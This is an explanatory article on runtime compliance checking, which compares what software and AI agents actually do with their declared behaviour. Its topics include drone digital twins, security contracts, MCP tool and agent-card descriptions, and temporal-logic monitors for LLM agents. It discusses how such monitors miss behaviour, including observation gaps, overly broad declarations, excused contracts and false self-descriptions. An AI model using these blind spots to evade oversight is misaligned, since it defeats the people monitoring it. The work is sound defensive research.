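# Runtime compliance checking of declared versus actual behaviour of software agents

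## What does it mean to check an agent's declared behaviour against what it does?

Runtime compliance checking means comparing what a software agent does while it runs with an advance statement of what it will do. The agent might be a program from an unknown publisher, the control software of a drone, or an AI system that calls other programs as tools. The statement might be a mathematical model, a contract, or a few sentences of plain English. The usual purpose is to help a person or another machine decide whether to rely on an agent they don't control.

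*Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) illustrates the idea with two drones. Drone 1 comes close to Drone 2, which may be misbehaving because of a fault or by design. Drone 1 has little chance to learn how Drone 2 behaves by flying near it, since it must avoid a collision. It therefore requests a model of Drone 2's intended behaviour, and Drone 2 sends a digital twin, an executable abstract model of itself that takes in live data. Drone 1 inspects the model for malicious actions and, if it finds none, compares the model with Drone 2's actual behaviour as the two fly. If Drone 2 departs from the model, Drone 1 can report it to the authority that governs the population of machines. The authority can lower Drone 2's reputation and watch it more closely. If the reputation falls too low or the threat grows too high, the authority can also put safeguards on how Drone 2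 operates.

### The terms

Drone 1 is the *trustor*, the party that decides whether to rely on another, and Drone 2 is the *trustee*, the agent being judged. The digital twin is Drone 2's *declaration*, a term for anything an agent or its maker states in advance about the agent's behaviour, in any form. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of Drone 2's observable actions in one run. A *monitor* is the program that compares the trace with the declaration and outputs a *verdict*.

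The contents of a trace depend on what the monitor can observe. A drone's trace may contain positions, speeds and turns. In *Model-Carrying Code*, Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2003) studied ordinary downloaded programs and recorded their system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or sends data. A monitor can sometimes observe much less of an AI agent. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) separates agents whose tool calls an auditor can see from agents that expose only their inputs and outputs.

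Judging trust is a separate step that comes after the verdict. The monitor on Drone 1 can establish that Drone 2 has left its declared path, but Drone 1 must then decide whether to report it, steer away or carry on, and the governing authority makes its own decision after that. Any difference between trace and declaration is a *deviation*, whatever its cause or importance. A *breach* is a deviation that breaks a commitment the trustor relies on. Suppose Drone 2 reaches a waypoint two seconds later than its twin predicted, and then passes ten metres from Drone 1 after declaring that it always keeps forty metres away. Both are deviations, but only the near miss is a breach.

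*Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) does not make this distinction. It treats a departure from the twin as a violation of the declared contract that breaks trust, and the observing drone responds by avoiding the other drone, slowing down or stopping. That response is sensible in flight, but applying the same rule to reputations is harsher, and Buhnova warns that a very sensitive monitor may report a well-behaved agent over a slight deviation.

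### Trust, honesty and openness

Buhnova takes a definition of trust from research on automation and extends it so that either party can be a person or a machine. Under the extended definition, trust is the trustor's attitude or belief that it will achieve a specific goal in its interaction with the trustee, under uncertainty and vulnerability. Drone 1 is uncertain because it does not know what Drone 2 will do, and vulnerable because it could crash if it guesses wrong.

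On this definition, trust belongs to the trustor and trustworthiness to the trustee, so the two may not match. A malicious machine can win undeserved trust by announcing cooperative goals, and a sound one can lose trust because its peers spread false reports about it. Trust is also asymmetric. Drone 1 may trust Drone 2 without Drone 2 trusting Drone 1, and in the scenario Drone 1 never offers a model of itself.

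The literature distinguishes direct trust, which rests on the trustor's own past and present experience of the trustee, from indirect trust, which rests on the trustee's reputation among peers or with an authority. A runtime check provides evidence for direct trust. Once Drone 1 reports its verdict to the authority, that verdict becomes indirect evidence for every other machine that consults the authority, so a mistake can cause harm well beyond the two machines involved in the check.

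According to Iqbal and colleagues, the check is meant to reflect *honesty*, which is consistency between declared and actual behaviour, and *openness*, which is transparency about intended behaviour. Buhnova classes both as "social metrics", along with benevolence, integrity and altruism, and separates them from measures of service quality such as reliability and accuracy.

In this literature, "honesty" is best read as a technical term for agreement between declaration and trace, with no implication about motive, because a monitor can detect only that the two differ. Sekar and colleagues note that when a downloaded program departs from its model, either the producer misrepresented the program on purpose or the model failed to capture everything the program can do. They conclude that the only safe course is to stop the program, because the user cannot tell these cases apart. With AI control,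 a deviation can also be a sign of adaptation, even of improvement, because an intelligent controller may give different outputs for the same inputs at different times, as Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur (2022) point out in *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots*.

An agent can also be honest and open in the full technical sense and still be harmful. An example is a drone whose model includes ramming other drones, and which then rams one. This is why Drone 1 has to inspect the model before relying on it.

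Openness raises a different difficulty because the monitor does not measure it. Drone 2 discloses nothing more after it hands over its twin, and the twin may disclose very little. If the twin permits Drone 2 to fly anywhere at any speed, no trace can contradict it, and Drone 2 will have a perfect record for honesty despite declaring almost nothing. A declaration's *breadth* is how much behaviour it permits, so a good record against a broad declaration is weak evidence of anything.

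### What the check is not

Many security systems watch programs without comparing their behaviour with any declaration. The most familiar enforce the trustor's own rules, as when a phone or an operating system blocks whatever its owner has forbidden, regardless of what the program's maker promised. Massacci and Siahaan (2009), in *Inclusion Matching Implementation of Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)*, call the platform's rules a policy and the application's claim about itself a contract. Their examples of rules show how much the two can differ. A phone operator's policy might allow only secure connections once an application has opened the user's contacts, while the application's contract might rule out all connections after that point. An application that then opens a secure connection complies with the operator's policy but breaks its own contract.

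Sekar and colleagues argue that such a departure often matters even if it breaks none of the trustor's rules. They describe a program that reads image files and saves them back with a small preview added. Any policy that lets this program do its job must let it write to the images. An attacker who makes the program delete an image instead may therefore stay within the policy, but a monitor that checks the program against its model would very probably catch the attack, because the producer's account of normal use is narrower than any rule the user would think to write. The argument depends on the model being good, since a monitor enforcing a model with gaps also stops legitimate work that the policy would have allowed.

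Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with records of its past behaviour, so it detects change. A program that has leaked data since it was installed looks normal, and a legitimate feature may look suspicious the first time anyone uses it. With a declaration, the monitor can check even the first run. The two approaches can still share techniques. For example, Sekar and colleagues build their models from system calls recorded in test runs, a method they developed from earlier work on intrusion detection. The model counts as a declaration because the producer ships it with the program as an account of what the program does.

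Red Hat's auditing tool, AgentTrust, makes both comparisons. It sends an AI weather agent questions that fall within the agent's declared skill and records which tools the agent calls. If the agent answers such a question from memory, without the usual call, AgentTrust flags an anomaly relative to that record. If the record contains a tool that fits none of the declared skills, AgentTrust has found a deviation from the declaration. Only the second finding strictly needs the agent's description of itself. However, Red Hat also counts an answer from memory against the agent because it reads the description as implying live weather data.

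A checker can also inspect an agent before it runs and leave it alone afterwards. In the proof-carrying code of Necula and Lee, an operating system publishes a safety policy and a program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Once the system has validated the proof, it can run the program without further checks. NVIDIA now scans agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads and follows. Among other risks, the scanner looks for mismatches between a skill's declared purpose, the access it requests and the behaviour bundled into it. Inspection can catch problems before they cause harm. However, Sekar and colleagues observe that code analysis works in practice mainly on source code, while users mostly receive binaries, and that practical difficulties had confined proofs largely to basic properties such as memory safety.

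When an agent runs on someone else's server, the party relying on it may be able to check only its declaration. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, built a tool to screen agent cards, the structured files in which AI agents list their skills for other agents under the Agent2Agent protocol. With the best of nine language models as judge, the tool caught 97.0% of 600 manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of 60 untouched ones. This result does not establish that an agent with a clean card behaves as the card describes, and the paper leaves monitoring agents once they start work to future research.

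### From mobile code to AI agents

The idea took shape in research on mobile code, meaning programs that travel over a network to the machine that runs them. Sekar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2001), in *Model-carrying code (MCC)*, proposed that such a program should arrive with a concise model of its security-relevant behaviour. At first, the user checked the model against a policy and a monitor then enforced the policy. By 2003 the monitor was enforcing the model itself, which is runtime compliance checking in the sense used here. Dragoni, Massacci and colleagues (2007), in *Security-by-Contract*, developed a similar scheme for mobile code and argued that a digital signature should bind a program to a contract as well as certify its origin. An extension, *Security-by-Contract-with-Trust for Mobile Devices*, updated the contract provider's trust level according to how the program behaved.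 Martinelli and Matteucci (2011), in *Security and Trust*, measured trust in an application by its adherence to its contract and reduced that trust when the application departed from it.

Digital twins entered the field around 2019, when Buhnova and others explored using them to test a software update in simulation before letting it control a vehicle. Iqbal and Buhnova's *Model-based Approach for Building Trust in Autonomous Drones through Digital Twins* (2022) introduced the two-drone scenario. A year later, Iqbal and colleagues presented a twin in the form of a state machine with built-in safety rules.

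The declarations used for AI agents are newer and looser. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI agents find and call tools, both rely on descriptions that a language model reads. In Agent2Agent these descriptions are called agent cards. Their public use is still small, and when Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains, they collected 310 cards. Publishers can sign their cards, but a valid signature establishes only who published a card, not whether its claims are true. Dragoni and colleagues wanted to close much the same gap in 2007. The older models and contracts were written for a checker to use, whereas agent cards, as Red Hat puts it, "were designed for discovery and routing, not for enforcement". Red Hat's own tool still audits agents after the fact. *Skills as Verifiable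 Artifacts* (2026) goes further for agent skills that have passed a testing stage. Its runtime checks the operations a skill issues during a session and aborts the session if the check fails.

The same three questions come up across these quite different systems. How is behaviour compared with the declaration, which may be a precise automaton or an English sentence? When does a deviation matter enough to act on? What happens to the judgement about the agent if the declaration was inaccurate?

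## What can a declaration say, and who checks the declaration itself?

A monitor can check an agent's behaviour only against what the agent's declaration covers, and coverage varies widely. Some declarations specify which file a program may open and at what point in its run, while others are a single sentence.

### A model shipped with the program

Sekar and colleagues illustrate model-carrying code with a small program that searches a web server's log for signs of attack. The program downloads a known attack pattern from a central server, reads the log and writes any matches to a file. In simplified notation, its model looks like this:

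```
socket -> sd;  connect(sd);  send(sd);  recv(sd)
open "/var/log/httpd/access_log", read only  -> log
open "/tmp/logfile", write only              -> out
close(sd)
repeat:  read(log), sometimes followed by write(out)
close(log);  close(out)
```

The model is a state machine with variables. Its states mark how far the program has got, and its variables (sd, log and out) store values such as the number that the operating system gives to an open file. Without the variables, a monitor could detect that the program was writing but not which file it was writing to.

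The producer can generate such a model automatically by running the program through its test suite while a logger records every system call, its arguments and the place in the program it came from. Each of these places becomes a state in the model. A learning algorithm then looks for arguments that always match, such as a number returned by one call and used by the next, and drops any relationship that fails in a later run. If calls from one place use too many different file names, the algorithm replaces the names with their longest common prefix. For http-analyze, a log analyser, the model had 158 states and 391 transitions.

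### A contract over sensitive calls

In security-by-contract, the developer usually writes the contract. *Security by Contract on the .NET Platform*, by Desmet, Joosen and colleagues, defines a contract as an upper bound on what an application will do. For example, the contract for a tourist guide on a handheld computer states that the application will use the navigation system, open a window on the screen and access nothing else.

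Developers can write contracts and device owners can write policies in the same language, ConSpec, which Aktug and Naliuka (2007), in *ConSpec*, designed for the purpose. A rule that caps an application's network traffic at 1,000 bytes comes out roughly as follows:

```
state:               bytesSent = 0
before Send(data):   allow if bytesSent + length(data) <= 1000
after Send(data):    add the number of bytes sent to bytesSent
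```

Once the application has sent 950 bytes, an attempt to send another 55 fails. The same mechanism can also express rules about the order of actions. In one of Aktug and Naliuka's examples, an application may open network connections freely until it reads an existing file. After that, it needs the user's approval for each connection.

Aktug and Naliuka deliberately kept the language small. A contract's memory can hold only whole numbers, short texts and true-or-false values, and its updates cannot contain loops. With these limits, a phone can automatically check whether a contract fits inside a policy. No program could do this for every contract in a richer language.

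### A digital twin built from a hazard analysis

The twin that Iqbal and colleagues published in 2023 is a state machine with 23 states, developed from a list of things that could go wrong. They used systems-theoretic process analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control and not just of single components. The analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous if the drone gave them, failed to give them or gave them at the wrong moment. One hazard in the study is a drone coming too close to another. The analyst then looks for causes, such as a lost connection, bad weather or an internal fault, and sets rules to keep the drone out of danger. These include a minimum separation of 40 metres, a larger gap in bad weather, a weight below 20 kg and a requirement to notify neighbouring drones of turns and changes of speed.

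The engineers then turn the rules into states and transitions. Part of the result, in shortened form, is:

```
S3   flight navigation:   object found -> S5;  otherwise -> S8
S5   object detection:    object slow to clear -> S4 (stop)
                          object still there -> S6 (contingency plan)

or S7 (change lane)
S20  maintain distance:   keep an appropriate distance -> S9
```

The list of requirements specifies 40 metres, but state S20 specifies only an "appropriate distance", so a monitor with only the state machine could not determine whether a gap of ten metres was a breach. The speed states have a similar weakness. From S9 the drone can move to states for keeping its distance, holding its speed, accelerating or decelerating, which together allow any change of speed. Only the conditions on those moves restrict its behaviour, and the study words them loosely, for example as a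 route that is "safe and clear".

A table of expected ranges would supply the missing numbers. Two of the study's rules would become the entries "separation: at least 40 m" and "weight: under 20 kg", and a monitor could test the first against every position reading. The table wouldn't specify the order of events, though, so it works better as an addition to the state machine than as a replacement.

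The study is a proof of concept, useful as a worked example of how to derive a declaration from hazards. It contains no measured detection or false alarm rate, so it is unknown whether a monitor using this twin would detect dangerous drones or wrongly flag safe ones. Iqbal and colleagues leave the evaluation by runtime compliance checking to future work.

### A description in ordinary language

The declarations of AI agents are mostly prose. In a sample agent card from the Agentic AI Foundation, the agent's only skill has the description "Say hi." A specimen in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that deals with tools, is a little fuller:

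```
name:         get_weather
description:  Get current weather information for a location
input:        location (text, required)
```

An agent skill opens with a similar header. Agent Skills' *Specification* gives "Extract PDF text, fill forms, merge files. Use when handling PDFs" as a sample description, and "Helps with PDFs" as a poor one. The advice is meant to help an AI agent recognise when a skill is relevant, but the second description would be poor for a monitor too, because it arguably covers even a skill that emails a user's PDFs to a stranger.

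Software can check some of this material. An MCP tool may come with an output schema that sets out the form of its results, and the specification requires the server to follow it. The schema for one sample weather tool requires a temperature, a humidity and a description of conditions. A program can confirm that the temperature is a number, but the schema sets no range, so minus 400 degrees Celsius would pass. A correct reading for the wrong city would also pass. The checking program for agent skills does even less, covering only the header format and the naming rules.

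Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the Agent2Agent protocol, calls the skills on an agent card "largely a descriptive concept" and explains them as things the agent is likely to succeed at. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, a 2026 paper on robots run by language models, distinguishes such descriptions from commitments. It treats a skill as advice that the model may weigh, and a tool as a contract, because software can check every call to it. It therefore requires anything that moves the robot to be a tool.

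### How the forms compare

| Form | Does it forbid undeclared behaviour? | Can it express order, time and data values? | Who writes it? | Can software read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of system calls | Yes | Order and data values, but no timing | The producer's tools, from test runs | Yes |
| ConSpec contract | Only for the calls it names | Order and data values; no clock of its own | The developer, sometimes from a template | Yes |
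| Drone twin | In principle, though its states allow most manoeuvres | Order and predicted positions, with few fixed limits | Engineers, from a hazard analysis | Yes, except for conditions left in words |
| Agent card, tool description or skill | No | Anything, but in prose; schemas fix the type of data | The publisher | Only the format and schemas; the rest takes a language model |

How a scheme treats undeclared behaviour probably matters most to a trustor. Under model-carrying code, any system call outside the model ends the program. A ConSpec contract restricts only the calls it names, each of which fails if none of its listed conditions holds. It allows all other calls, so an application under the 1,000-byte rule could delete every file on the device without breaking its contract.

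MCP handles missing declarations differently. A tool's publisher can add annotations that mark it as, for example, read-only or destructive. If the annotations are missing, the program that uses the tool should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them and reaches outside its own environment. In a post for Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers say that programs vary in how strictly they follow these defaults, and that the annotations are hints, not contracts. The protocol therefore does not stop a tool from ignoring its own annotations. The "allowed-tools" line in an agent skill, which is optional and experimental, lists tools that may run without further approval. Despite its name, it does not ban other tools.

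*AgentBound* (2025) adds stricter controls on top of MCP. It gives each MCP server a file that lists the capabilities the server needs, then starts the server in a sealed container with no privileges. The server receives only the capabilities that the file declares and the user approves, so it cannot gain undeclared access. However, the list does not restrict the order in which the server uses its capabilities. A server allowed to read files and use the network can read a private file and then send it out. Aktug and Naliuka's rule would interrupt that sequence.

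Requiring a fixed order of calls suits AI agents poorly, since an agent may reach a good result by many routes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore proposes contracts for company agents that specify a class of acceptable outcomes instead of a sequence of calls. An agent can satisfy such a contract by solving the problem, declining with a proper explanation or passing the case to someone else, provided it also respects the contract's preconditions and limits. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) keeps rules about order but states them in temporal logic, which can require a response without fixing every step before it.

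### The two-step argument

However precise a declaration is, it comes from the party under suspicion. Sekar and colleagues give an argument for how a user can get some assurance from it anyway. Let B[A] be the set of all traces that program A can produce, B[M] the traces that its model M permits, and B[P] the traces that the user's policy P permits. The user needs two things to be true:

- B[A] ⊆ B[M], meaning that everything the program does lies within the model
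- B[M] ⊆ B[P], meaning that everything the model permits lies within the policy

It follows that B[A] ⊆ B[P], so the program obeys the policy. This is useful in practice because users rarely have source code to analyse. The model is much simpler than the program, so a verifier can compare it with the policy before the program runs. While the program runs, a monitor stops it at the first call outside the model, so whatever actually executes stays within B[M].

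The verifier compares the model with the policy by searching for a trace that the model permits and the policy forbids. Suppose a user wants to run the log analyser under a policy of no network access and no writing to files. The verifier finds two conflicts, because the program opens an internet connection and writes to /tmp/logfile. The user might decide that both are reasonable and adopt a looser policy, which permits writing in the /tmp folder and forbids new network connections only after the program has opened a sensitive file. The model fits this policy because the program connects to its server before it opens the log. For the three real programs that Sekar and colleagues tested, such checks took 0.7 to 1.8 milliseconds.

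Without the monitor, a malicious producer can ship the harmless model above with a program that reads the log, opens a second connection and uploads everything. The model passes the policy check, and nothing stops the upload. If the user keeps the monitor but skips the policy check, the producer can declare the upload in the model, like the drone that declares it will ram others, and the monitor will allow it.

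Even with both steps, the conclusion covers only what the trace can show. Sekar and colleagues leave out policies on information flow and covert channels, which they consider impossible or impractical to enforce this way. For example, a program allowed to contact its server might encode a secret in the timing of its requests.

The policy also has to be the right one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which two parties sign a formal contract, and a gate run by a third party requires a proof for each call an AI agent makes before executing it. The paper proves that the contract's constraints then hold for every agent, including malicious ones, but acknowledges that enforcement cannot repair an agreement that "says the wrong thing".

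### Who checks, and when

Security-by-contract carries out the two steps at different stages of an application's life. Aktug and Naliuka illustrate this with a phone user, Alice, whose policy limits each application to five text messages a day. She wants Weather, which sends one message each morning to request a forecast, and HappyBirthday, which sends a greeting to each contact on their birthday.

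The first step, checking that the program matches its contract, takes place during development, when powerful computers and the source code are available. A trusted third party can analyse the application and sign it together with its contract, or the developer can attach a formal proof that the two agree. If neither is feasible, the developer can build a monitor into the application.

The second step, from contract to policy, happens when Alice installs the applications. Weather's contract allows one message a day, which fits her limit of five. HappyBirthday's contract allows one message per birthday, and since nobody knows in advance how many that will be, her phone cannot match the contract to the policy. Weather therefore runs without a monitor, while HappyBirthday runs with one that stops it if it tries to send a sixth message. *Security-By-Contract for the Future Internet* (Massacci,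 Piessens and Siahaan, 2009) divides the work in the same way and treats monitoring as something a device may not need.

This arrangement saves running time, but nothing monitors Weather once Alice has installed it, so she has to rely on the proof or on the third party that signed the contract. Desmet and colleagues criticise ordinary software signatures partly because a commercial certifier had already signed malware. A signature on a contract has a more exact meaning, but a careless certifier could still sign a false contract. HappyBirthday is monitored, but its monitor enforces Alice's policy and not the application's contract. If HappyBirthday sent three messages on a day without birthdays, it would break its contract, but the monitor would not stop it.

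A developer can also split one rule set between the certifier and a monitor. Desmet and colleagues imagine an old application that must not use the network or write more than 1,000 bytes to disk. The certifier can confirm the network rule by finding no network code. The disk limit is hard to establish by reading the code, so the developer builds in a monitor for that rule alone, and the certifier signs for both.

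Checks on the declarations of AI agents tend to focus on who issued them. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat an agent card as untrusted input and describes how a signature can reveal tampering. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a stricter check for MCP servers. Before connecting, the host fetches a signed statement of the server's security clearance. It refuses the connection if it doesn't recognise the signer, if the signer isn't authorised to grant that clearance, or if the clearance is too low for the job. A server therefore cannot raise its own clearance. But the check only compares a statement with a requirement, so it provides no evidence that the server will behave well after it connects.

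AgentBound comes closer to the full argument. Its container keeps the server within the declared capabilities, and the user's consent takes the place of the policy. But consent is a weak substitute if the requests are frequent. In the experience of Sekar and colleagues, users give up after perhaps three prompts and either discard the program or click "yes to all".

### Breadth, under-declaration and over-declaration

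A declaration's breadth is the extent of B[M] in the notation of the two-step argument. The real log analyser, http-analyze, creates dozens of files in each of two folders, btn and www. The summary shown to the user contains only "btn/\*" and "www/\*", which stand for any file in those folders. Sekar and colleagues estimate that a system that prompted for each file separately would have interrupted the user nearly 100 times. But a monitor working from the summary would not detect it if the program started to write an unfamiliar file in btn.

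*Under-declaration* means an agent does, or can do, things its declaration leaves out, so part of B[A] lies outside B[M]. The MCP maintainers give the example of a server that marks a tool as read-only when the tool deletes files. That would be a lie or a serious mistake, but under-declaration can also arise in honest work, because a model learned from test runs omits any behaviour the tests didn't exercise.

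*Over-declaration* is the opposite fault, in which the declaration lists things that the agent does not or cannot do. The model of the small log analyser permits a write after every read, but the program reads one byte at a time and writes only when it has reached the end of a line and found a match. The model therefore covers many traces that will never occur. The excess is harmless here, but in other cases it can make the verifier report a policy conflict over something the program could never do. The user may then reject a safe program or loosen the policy for no reason.

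When a producer chooses how to build a model, reducing one fault tends to increase the other. Careful analysis of the source code can guarantee that the model has no gaps, but the model tends to include impossible sequences. Learning the model from test runs avoids most of those sequences but risks gaps. Sekar and colleagues used test runs, partly because their source-code tool was not ready. They expected gaps to be rare if the producer tested thoroughly, but their published results cover model size and checking speed, not how often a well-behaved program strayed outside its model.

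## How does a monitor compare a run with a declaration, step by step?

An AI agent that summarises a user's email might carry the declaration "read, then summarise, then show; never send". Each run handles one message. The monitor observes what the agent does and translates each observation into one of the declaration's four verbs. It then updates its record of how far the agent has got and outputs a verdict, and some part of the system responds.

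To keep that record, the monitor uses an automaton, which for this declaration needs five states:

```
waiting:       read       -> has mail
has mail:      summarise  -> has summary
has summary:   show       -> shown
shown:         no further action allowed
violated:      no way out
```

If the agent takes one of the four actions and the current state doesn't list it, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there. A send leads there from every state. Showing something before there is a summary also leads there, although the user would probably regard only the send as a breach. The English sentence leaves open whether an agent that starts to "read, then summarise, then show" must finish, but the automaton requires it to, so an agent that reads a message and then stops has broken this declaration.

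| Trace | States after each event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| read, summarise, show, end of run | has mail, has summary, shown | Satisfied |
| read, send | has mail, violated | Violated at the second event |
| read, summarise | has mail, has summary | Still open |

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes an early example of this design, a two-state automaton that lets a program send messages until it reads a file and forbids sending after that.

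### Choosing where to observe

The table labels events "read" and "send", but raw events rarely carry such labels. In a log of system calls, reading mail and sending mail may both appear as a program exchanging data with a server. If the mail service handles both through one encrypted web address, a monitor on the network cannot distinguish them either. Tool calls are easier to interpret because each has a name and arguments. However, the agent may never call a tool to summarise, since the language model can write the summary itself. A monitor that needs to detect that step must also observe calls to the model.

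*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, which attaches monitors to AI agents at several such points. It covers tool requests under MCP, messages under the Agent2Agent protocol, and steps inside LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of connected steps. AgenticRV records only what passes through its own wrappers. In one of Ferrando's demonstrations, the agent contacts a local language model over plain HTTP, so AgenticRV records no model events. With that setup, the mail monitor would receive a read followed by a show and wrongly report a violation.

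The observation point also determines whether the monitor can stop an action or only detect it. AgenticRV can hold a wrapped tool request until the monitors return their verdicts, but it cannot hold a status update from a remote agent, because the update describes something that has already happened. A monitor that reads a log of sent mail can therefore detect a breach of the declaration, but to prevent one it has to intercept requests to the sending tool.

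### Translating events into the declaration's vocabulary

AgenticRV translates each event in two stages. It first selects the parts that a particular monitor is allowed to receive, then converts them into the terms that monitor uses. For example, the mail monitor might receive the name of each tool but not the text of the messages, which protects the user's privacy.

The selection can remove too much. Suppose one tool both saves drafts and delivers mail, depending on an argument. If the monitor receives only the tool's name, a run that saves a draft looks the same as a run that sends a message, and no monitor could give the right verdict on both. Ferrando turns this into a general condition. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from trace τ, and b(τ) the correct answer for that trace. An exact monitor exists only if, for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur:

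obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

Ferrando tested the condition on a scripted agent that handles security incidents and must get approval for each incident before reporting on it. Across seven scenarios, the agent made eight reporting requests, six of them unsafe. With full information, the monitors blocked those six and allowed the other two. When Ferrando removed the labels that tied each event to an incident, the monitors allowed a report on one incident after an approval for another. The agent obtained approvals through a local tool, so when the approval monitor received only the MCP traffic, it missed them and both legitimate reports were blocked.

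Event selection also affects how the monitor measures time. A rule might require approval within the last six steps, where a step is an event that reaches the monitor. If the selection drops routine events, an old approval looks recent.

### Advancing by one event

Once an event has its label, the monitor looks up the current state, finds the entry for that event and moves to the state listed there. It doesn't need to reread the trace. Engineers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and a program generates the automaton from the formula.

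The automaton can grow exponentially with the rules, as Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith note in *Monitoring norms* (2018), a survey of the field. ContrAgent, the system described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, avoids building the full automaton by keeping only the part of the formula that the agent has yet to satisfy and simplifying it after each event. The work per event then doesn't depend on the run's length, but ContrAgent sometimes reports a violation later than the full automaton would.

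An automaton that reads only the names of actions cannot detect a bad summary. The mail agent could read a message, invent a meeting that isn't in it, and show the result, all within the permitted sequence of actions. *AgentLTL* (2026) partly addresses this by checking whether every entity in the agent's answer appears in some tool result, as well as checking the order of tool calls and whether a required call took place. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses MonPoly, a monitor for a logic that can refer to data values, so that one rule can apply to every recipient or file. That study replays recorded runs instead of running live agents, so it can compare several rule sets and monitors on the same behaviour.

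### Why two verdicts are not enough

After the trace "read, summarise", the user has no summary yet, but the agent may still show it. A monitor that can output only "true" (satisfied) or "false" (violated) would therefore be wrong either way. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". Its monitor outputs "false" as soon as no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, "true" as soon as every continuation would, and "inconclusive" until then.

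"Inconclusive" still covers two quite different situations. After "read, summarise" the mail agent owes the user something. After "read, summarise, show" it owes nothing, but it could still send a message before the run ends. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split the middle value into "possibly true" and "possibly false" to mark this difference. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) defines four corresponding values for runs that come to an end:

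| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Nothing the agent does later can break the rule | The rule "don't send before showing", once the agent has shown the summary without sending |
| Temporarily satisfied | The run would pass if it ended now, but could still fail | The full declaration after "read, summarise, show" |
| Temporarily violated | The run would fail if it ended now, but could still pass | The full declaration after "read, summarise" |
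| Permanently violated | Nothing the agent does later can repair the run | The full declaration after "read, send" |

When the run ends, no continuations are left, so the monitor evaluates the complete trace. The complying run therefore counts as satisfied only once it is over. Until then its verdict is temporary, because a later send would violate "never send".

### Why a promise to act needs a deadline

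If an agent declares that it will not do something, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the agent does it, for example when the mail agent sends a message. Rules of this kind are *safety properties*, meaning that every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and no later step can undo it. Schneider proved that a monitor that only watches a program run and stops it when necessary cannot enforce any other kind of rule.

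While a run continues, a monitor can't report a violation of "The agent will eventually show the summary", because the summary might still come. Schneider discusses the same problem with a policy that nobody should be denied a resource forever. The policy becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum waiting time. The mail agent could declare that it will show a summary within 30 seconds of reading the message, and the monitor could then report a violation if no summary has appeared when the 30 seconds are up. If runs do end, the end of a run also works as a deadline.

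With a deadline, the monitor can detect the failure but can't prevent it. Blocking can stop an unwanted send, but it can't produce a missing summary or keep the deadline from passing. ContrAgent partly addresses this with rules that require a particular tool call as the agent's next action. It reminds the agent of the requirement and rejects any other call, but an agent that then does nothing will still end the session without doing what it promised.

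A monitor cannot check some declarations even with a deadline. For example, the agent's maker might declare that a summary never reveals anything about the user's other messages. Whether the summary leaks information depends partly on what the agent would have written if those messages had been different, and a single trace does not contain that. For this reason, Schneider excludes information flow from what such monitors can enforce.

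### When the environment is at fault

The mail agent can also fail because the mail server is down. An *assume-guarantee contract* allows for this by stating a guarantee and the assumption under which it applies. Let A be the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds, G the set in which the guarantee holds, and M the set of behaviours the agent can produce. The agent satisfies the contract if M ⊆ G ∪ Ā, where Ā is everything outside A. This means that the guarantee holds in every behaviour the agent can produce that meets the assumption.

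ContrAgent checks the assumption and the guarantee separately and combines the results into one of three values:

- *idle*, if the assumption has permanently failed
- *fail*, if the guarantee has permanently failed and the assumption has not
- *active*, in every other case

For the mail agent, the assumption might be that the server returns the message whenever the agent asks for it, and the guarantee might be the original declaration.

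| Trace | Value |
|---|---|
| read (message arrives), summarise, show, end of run | Active |
| read (message arrives), send | Fail |
| read (message arrives), summarise | Active, but fail if the run ends here |
| read (server error), end of run | Idle |

The server error makes the contract idle, which excuses the agent for the missing summary. The name "active" is slightly misleading because it covers both an agent with work left to do and one that has finished everything.

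The excuse can also cover too much. Under these definitions an idle contract stays idle whatever the agent does next, so after a server error the agent could send the user's mail to a stranger without failing the contract. The excuse can even apply retroactively. If the agent sends a message and the server breaks down afterwards, a check of the finished trace outputs "idle". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that if an assumption depends on later events, blame stays conditional until the run is complete. Because a server error doesn't justify sending mail, a safer design would put "never send" in a separate contract with no assumption.

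The situation can still be unsafe even when the agent is excused. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) wanted to prove that a simulated car's control program would always eventually either believe conditions were safe or brake. For a version that let the driver override the automatic brakes, they could prove this only by assuming that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe. In the simulator, a driver could violate that assumption and crash the car. A monitor checking the assumption logged the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a deployed system should then hand control to a human or a failsafe, or reassess its own safety. For a trustor, an idle contract is similarly a warning that the guarantee no longer protects them.

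### Responding to a violation

When the mail agent asks to send a message, a monitor that holds the request can block it. No mail then leaves the machine, but AgenticRV still records the attempt, separately from completed actions.

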